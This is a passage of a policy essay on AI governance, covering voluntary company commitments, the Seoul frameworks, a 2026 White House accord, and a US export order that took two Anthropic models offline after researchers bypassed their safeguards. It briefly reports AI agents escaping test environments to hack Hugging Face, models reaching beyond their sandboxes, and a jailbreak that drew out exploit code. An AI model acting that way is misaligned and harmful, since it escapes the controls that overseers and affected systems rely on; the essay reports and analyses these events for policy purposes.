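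Later events make the charge harder to sustain, at least in Europe. Two years after the guidelines, the Commission proposed the AI Act. The final law bans social scoring but exempts military systems, so Metzinger got only part of his list. The US government endorsed the OECD's principles in 2019 and has collected promises from companies for years, but Congress has passed no comparable law on AI. Whether legislators want to regulate seems to matter much more than whether they already have a set of principles, though the principles are certainly useful to a company lobbying against a bill.

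The better defence of soft law is that it can be useful even if it does not change developers' behaviour by itself. If governments can't agree on binding duties, a weak text may be the only one available, and negotiating it can show where they do agree. The G7 presented its code as temporary from the start, calling on developers to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Bletchley also led to the international report on AI safety by Bengio and colleagues, which gives governments with very different policies a common body of evidence.

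Some non-binding texts have later become law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no legal force when it was adopted in 1948, but governments later used it as the basis for two binding treaties. Those treaties came into force only in 1976, and few people expect governments to have 28 years to act on AI. Non-binding principles are a good first step if someone has also planned the next step, ideally with a date. The G7 has so far followed up its AI principles only with voluntary reporting.

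### The companies ask and the United States refuses

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. On 23 September, the heads of three AI companies asked the UN Security Council for something firmer than principles. France had called the meeting, the Council's first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

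Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

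Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Altman telling the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". A company that accepts costly tests alone may lose ground to rivals that do not, and a standard that binds everyone would remove that problem. This is a reason to involve the UN even if, as a sceptic could argue, OpenAI and Anthropic don't need it to adopt a common format for incident reports. The requests were also specific enough to turn into rules, unlike most of the summit declarations.

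The American government rejected any new global body or rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The official American statement, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, adds that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios had taken the same position at the Council a year earlier, in September 2025, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

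The other permanent members were divided too. France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, while Russia argued that each state should decide its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology and promoted open-source models. Three of the five permanent members hold very different views from France and Britain, and each of the five can veto a resolution, so the Council is unlikely to produce binding standards.

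Smaller agreements look more promising. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which suggests that Washington objects more to global institutions than to cooperation in general. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block those standards as well.

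## Do developers keep the promises they make?

Governments would have less need for binding standards if developers reliably kept their promises. Outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies, so most of the evidence concerns what the companies publish. One experiment also tested whether a written code of ethics changes the decisions of people who build software.

### Reading a code of ethics

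The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it is. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company.

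About half of the participants, chosen at random, learned only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others learned that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and got a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, many based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or answered "unsure". In one dilemma, they could copy company data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

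The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. In the hard-drive case, 84% of the professionals in each group chose to stay at the office. Leaving out the few students who had barely looked at the code did not change the results.

This result doesn't prove codes are useless. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with general encouragement. With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 15 percentage points. Earlier studies of other occupations had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

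The experiment also cannot show how a company would behave. The participants were individuals answering hypothetical questions, with no manager, launch date or competitor to worry about. The experiment did not test what happens when a company that endorses a code gives staff the time and authority to apply it, or when it ignores the code and hopes nobody notices.

In a side result, nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software hid its diesel cars' true emissions during official tests. None of them said they would write similar software, while the other students were more willing to. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases with known consequences may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But the study did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

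### Eight promises to the White House

Specific promises are easier to check than a code. Seven companies made eight of them to the White House in July 2023, another eight companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
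- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish their models' abilities and limits
- do research on risks to society
- use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from these promises. A company got a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the promise. The average score was 52%.

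| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| **83%** | OpenAI |
| **80%** | Anthropic |
| **77%** | Google |
| **73%** | Microsoft |
| **67%** | Amazon, Meta |
| **53%** | IBM |
| **50%** | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| **43%** | Cohere |
| **37%** | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| **13%** | Apple |

Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements. Another team would probably have given somewhat different scores, so the one-question gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is not meaningful. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is much larger, at 21 questions.

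The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The method measures disclosure, so a zero doesn't show that a company left its models unguarded, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Some of the 11 also had few valuable weights to protect, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to score two points out of three, so the other companies could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

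The second-lowest score was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for these scores. A company with a reward scheme would want to publicise it, because the scheme is useless if nobody knows about it.

Some scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that undermined it.

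The promises are worded so that companies can comply without achieving much. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta all had reward schemes, but that these left out important problems such as jailbreaks. OpenAI's scheme excluded any problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies, thought that even schemes with such gaps arguably kept the promise. The companies also promised to test models before release but did not say for how long. OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites.

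### Would the companies have done it anyway?

The study's scores don't show what a company would have done without the promise. For example, all 16 companies published their models' abilities, but doing so also helps advertise the models. OpenAI had already hired outsiders to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do this kind of testing.

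The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged less than 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the first group's extra time probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing business practices were probably closer to what the White House asked for. If so, much of the score reflects what kind of company signed early, and the promise itself may have changed little.

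The promise to share information with the government is the one most likely to have had a real effect. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored this point, for their 2024 testing agreements with the American safety institute. The promise may have made the agreements easier to negotiate, but the government also had to create a body that could receive the information, because the institute did not exist when the companies made the promise.

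### The Seoul promise and its deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. It would not develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

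Three of the 16 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). When METR updated that document in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, it counted 12 published frameworks, ten from the original 16 signatories and two from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined later. At most ten of the 16 therefore met the deadline, and one of them, xAI, had published only a draft.

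This is better evidence that a promise changed behaviour than anything in the White House scores. Seven of the original signatories produced a document they had not had before, several of them in the days around the summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Some might have written a framework eventually, because customers and European lawmakers were starting to ask similar questions, but probably not all in the same few weeks.

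Progress stopped soon after the deadline, and METR still counted 12 frameworks in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. Zhipu is now called Z.ai and makes the GLM models that AISI and CAISI have tested. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, but neither document fully meets the commitments the companies made in Seoul.

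The only penalty for companies that missed the deadline was appearing on METR's list. This probably matters little to a company whose customers have mostly never heard of the Seoul commitments.

Publishing a framework is also weak evidence of its quality. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. Each company sets its own thresholds and can keep the promise by making them so high or so vague that no model is ever likely to cross them.

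### Rewriting the frameworks

The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they explained the changes publicly, so rewriting a framework is not in itself a breach. Some changes were improvements. For example, later versions of METR's list no longer mark xAI's framework as a draft or OpenAI's as a beta. But the two developers with the oldest frameworks have loosened important parts of theirs.

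OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 with a version that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and now deals with it through its rules for models and users.

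Anthropic has changed its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model.

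The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separated the steps Anthropic would take regardless of what its competitors did from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public risk reports.

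Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The argument is serious, and the company explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Its promise to pause was valuable because it would apply even when pausing was hard, and outsiders who had relied on it learned that the company could withdraw it as pausing became harder. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control, which has no exception for what competitors do.

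OpenAI and Anthropic gave versions of the same reason, that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals don't share it. If that is right, promises by single companies will tend to weaken as competition grows, even if the companies were sincere when they made them. A joint promise could in principle avoid this.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 promises, did not sign.

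The accord is two pages long and has four main parts, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
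3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

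The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so not every later act of caution can be credited to the accord.

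The external auditor is probably the most important addition. In 2023 the companies promised to let outsiders attack their models, which can reveal a weak safeguard. An auditor would examine the company itself, for example by checking whether anyone responds when a monitoring system raises an alarm. Failures of that kind are almost impossible to detect from the finished model alone.

At first the accord had no dates and no stated monitoring system. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would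 lead it. In mid-October the task force told developers to report incidents. But in early November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported.

The dates came on 3 December, after the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | Each company should |
|---|---|
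| **31 December 2026** | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical safeguards |
| **31 January 2027** | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the accord much easier to check than it was in September, but large gaps remain. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have a date for hiring auditors but, as Stan notes, none for the auditors to finish. There is also no date for publishing the findings, so a company could meet every deadline without completing an audit or making any results public.

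### What gets a promise kept?

The White House, Seoul and accord promises all come from named companies, which is an advantage over principles and summit declarations addressed to everyone. The three sets of promises differ in how soon and how easily an outsider can tell whether a company has kept them.

| Promise | Deadline | What outsiders can check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House, 2023** | None | Whether a company has published evidence | No official body; researchers did so later |
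| **Seoul, 2024** | February 2025 | Whether a framework exists | METR keeps a public list |
| **Accord, 2026** | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Whether a company has hired an auditor, if it announces this | A White House task force, which has not said how |

The Seoul promise produced the clearest result because anyone could see, on a known date, whether a company had published a framework. The 2023 promise to empower trust and safety staff is hard to check because no particular day marks when a company broke it. Wang and colleagues had to invent their own tests for it, and only Google and Inflection passed.

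They recommend that future promises state what counts as success and apply only to companies for which they make sense. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, explaining what it did and whether it would have done so without the promise. Companies would be judging themselves, but a false statement about a specific act is riskier than silence, because a former employee can contradict it.

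What a developer stands to lose by keeping a promise matters as much as the promise's wording. Companies have readily described their models' abilities and published frameworks, which requires little sacrifice and can help sales. Anthropic's promise to pause was also fairly specific, but keeping it could have lost the company its place among the leading developers. A deadline could not have protected that promise, because it depended on whether safeguards had fallen behind, which Anthropic judged for itself. The company could also change the text, though some legislatures have begun to limit that freedom by making published frameworks enforceable.

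An auditor could take over part of that judgement, but financial auditing shows the danger of letting a company choose and pay its own auditor. The accord's auditors would be more useful if they reported to the task force as well as to the board, and if each company had to publish the auditor's name, the questions it examined and at least a summary of its findings. The task force could add those terms when it next meets the companies. Without them, the public may learn in January that all six companies have hired an auditor, but not whether any auditor has found a problem.

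## What happened when the United States blocked two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order under export law that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. This came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that made government testing voluntary. None of the promises developers have made gives a government the power to withdraw a model.

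### The order of 2 June

The administration had only recently begun to support testing. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the change largely to April, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities.

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost entirely about cybersecurity. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for measuring how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

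In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was still building met the definition, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait considerably longer than a month.

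The order states that it does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that statement covers only the section on testing, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department's action on 12 June therefore didn't breach the wording of the order, though few developers who read the word "voluntary" can have expected it.

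The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. It added that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

### From a reported flaw to a shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. The administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac.

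Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That evening, Anthropic announced that it had taken both models offline for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest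 AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It thought that recalling models over such a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

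Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

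On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the government's side of that comparison. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), contained 12 questions, including whether other public models had the same ability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would have to happen before the department lifted the controls.

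### Why did a ban on foreigners switch off everyone?

A chip exporter has a limited number of buyers and can check each one before shipping. But Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is and a payment card shows which bank they use, but neither reveals citizenship.

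Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners in the United States. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country has long counted as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose, so Anthropic would have needed to know people's immigration status as well as their nationality.

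Many users also reach a model indirectly. When a business builds Fable 5 into its programming tools, sales software or an automated agent, Anthropic sees requests from the business, not from the employee who typed them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look even for systems that might switch to a controlled model automatically.

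Anthropic switched off both models because that was the only quick way to be sure of complying, so Americans lost access too, even though the order was about foreigners. The company had no notice, and any mistake could have brought a penalty. With several months' notice, it could perhaps have made business customers certify who was using the models.

### What it took to restore the models

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the model, because officials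 could approve a short list of American organisations by name.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day, after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

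- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff helping the testers
- rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so the order can't have prompted all of them. The company did not say that the government had made them a condition of lifting the controls. They may have been a condition, or an offer that helped the talks progress.

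Anthropic had also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. The government has not published a score or a scale of its own.

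### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the department had never before used export controls against a specific AI model.

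Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

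The main legal doubt is whether using a model involves any export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators think the bureau lacks that power.

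Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department would probably answer that a foreign laboratory could copy Fable 5's abilities by distillation, so giving it access would in effect hand over the technology. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of doing this.

The argument has some merit as policy but fits the rules badly. Programmers write source code, which a computer then turns into object code, the form it can run. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though an expert can sometimes, with difficulty, recover the source code from it. If sharing object code doesn't count as releasing the source code, distillation is even less likely to count as releasing the model.

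The letter's geographic scope was also a problem, because the regulation on military intelligence concerns a defined set of countries and Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown accept that the models' capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but they found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

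Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, asked a judge on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. Even a legally doubtful power can be effective, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before contesting it.

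### Who decided, and on what evidence?

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI.

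This does not strictly contradict Transformer's report that CAISI's tests had little influence. The government may well have had an assessment from CAISI while senior officials acted mainly on Amazon's report.

The little that is public about CAISI's opinion doesn't support the government's case. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly failed. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and CAISI can't easily confirm or correct it because the administration stopped it from publishing assessments that same month.

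Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who took part in the decision, including Lutnick, Kessler, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, is not among them. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

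The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they had no formal vote in this case. Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval. The procedure is both fast and risky because very few people have to agree.

### GPT-5.6 and the request that was hard to refuse

On 25 June, with Fable 5 still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies the next day.

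OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, Fortune (2026) reported. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. The company accepted a short delay in the hope of a wider release within weeks. In early July the Commerce Department cleared the model for general release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, although no law required OpenAI to get clearance.

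OpenAI made its choice less than two weeks after seeing what could happen to a competitor. The president's order describes the framework as voluntary, but Kessler later made clear that a threat now backed it. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

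### Was the order justified?

The government's best argument for acting quickly is that Fable 5 was already on general release. If the bypass had given strangers the hacking ability of Mythos 5, attackers could have used it while officials gathered evidence. Missing a real threat might have harmed hospitals or banks far more than a false alarm would harm customers, who would lose access for a few weeks. Officials may also have had intelligence about foreign plans that they could not reveal.

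There is also a reasonable case for some secrecy, since publishing a working bypass would teach people to use it. But that doesn't explain why the letter didn't include the details for Anthropic, the only company able to fix the flaw. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the flaw, and a less drastic course was available. OpenAI took only one business day, and needed no legal order, to repair the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic might have taken longer to train a classifier, but it could have kept Fable 5 running under closer monitoring meanwhile. The department lifted its controls after a repair aimed at Amazon's technique, which suggests that this technique was the main concern, rather than some wider secret danger.

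Lutnick's letter was nevertheless far more powerful than any test, and it removed Fable 5 in an evening. Before the launch, the American government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. This gave the outside testers evidence, but none of them could have stopped the release. The officials who had the authority to block the model did not publish their evidence.

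Anthropic's case is hard to generalise from because the company was already in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that this had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Hostility may have made a harsh order more likely in June. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that it was not the only motive, though OpenAI received a request rather than the threat of prosecution that Anthropic faced.

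Anthropic obeyed the letter, but other developers might not. Anthropic is an American company with American staff, offices and customers, and it kept the model's weights on servers it could control. The same letter would have had little effect on a Chinese developer, and none on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It is also impossible to say whether the shutdown prevented any attacks, because nobody has published evidence that attackers were using the bypass.

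### The framework that companies could read but not copy

On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline. The official gave no details of how the government would measure models or report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The White House briefed companies the next day and planned to give details only to those taking part, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

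Most of what is known about the text comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the text covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had used them. Several officials would take part in the review, with no single office responsible for it. The government also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time for changes.

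The framework excludes open-weight models. This spares their developers a delay, and a voluntary American scheme could hardly bind Chinese companies anyway. But an early review would be more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a government can still order a company to switch off a closed model after its release, which is impossible with an open-weight one.

Secrecy also made the framework hard to use. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies could not photograph or scan the final document at the briefing and were working partly from memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Companies also still did not know exactly how to approach the government or who would review their models.

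By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the big companies that have read it. A smaller developer can't prepare for rules it has never seen, or judge whether to volunteer. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. No public version is known to have appeared by early December.

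In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the concentration of power in the NSA, whose director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it. If the agency makes a technical mistake, no outside expert could notice it. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should check the assessments, and that NIST should publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The research centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already do secret work for the government, so they could review the benchmark without making it public.

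## When do voluntary tests and promises become binding law?

A developer can ignore the White House's unpublished framework without breaking any law. Lawmakers in Europe and some American states have made some of leading developers' voluntary practices mandatory, such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, with penalties for developers that don't comply. The European Union has the strongest powers because its officials can also demand to test a model and order it off the market.

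### What European law asks of developers

*Article 53* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. In the earlier example of a refused loan, a bank that built its software on the model could insist on this information, but the applicant could not. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

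The extra duties for systemic-risk models, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, resemble the work of a safety institute. Developers must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

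The Act does not specify what counts as a good test or how many days "undue delay" allows. Most of that detail is in a separate code.

### The Code of Practice

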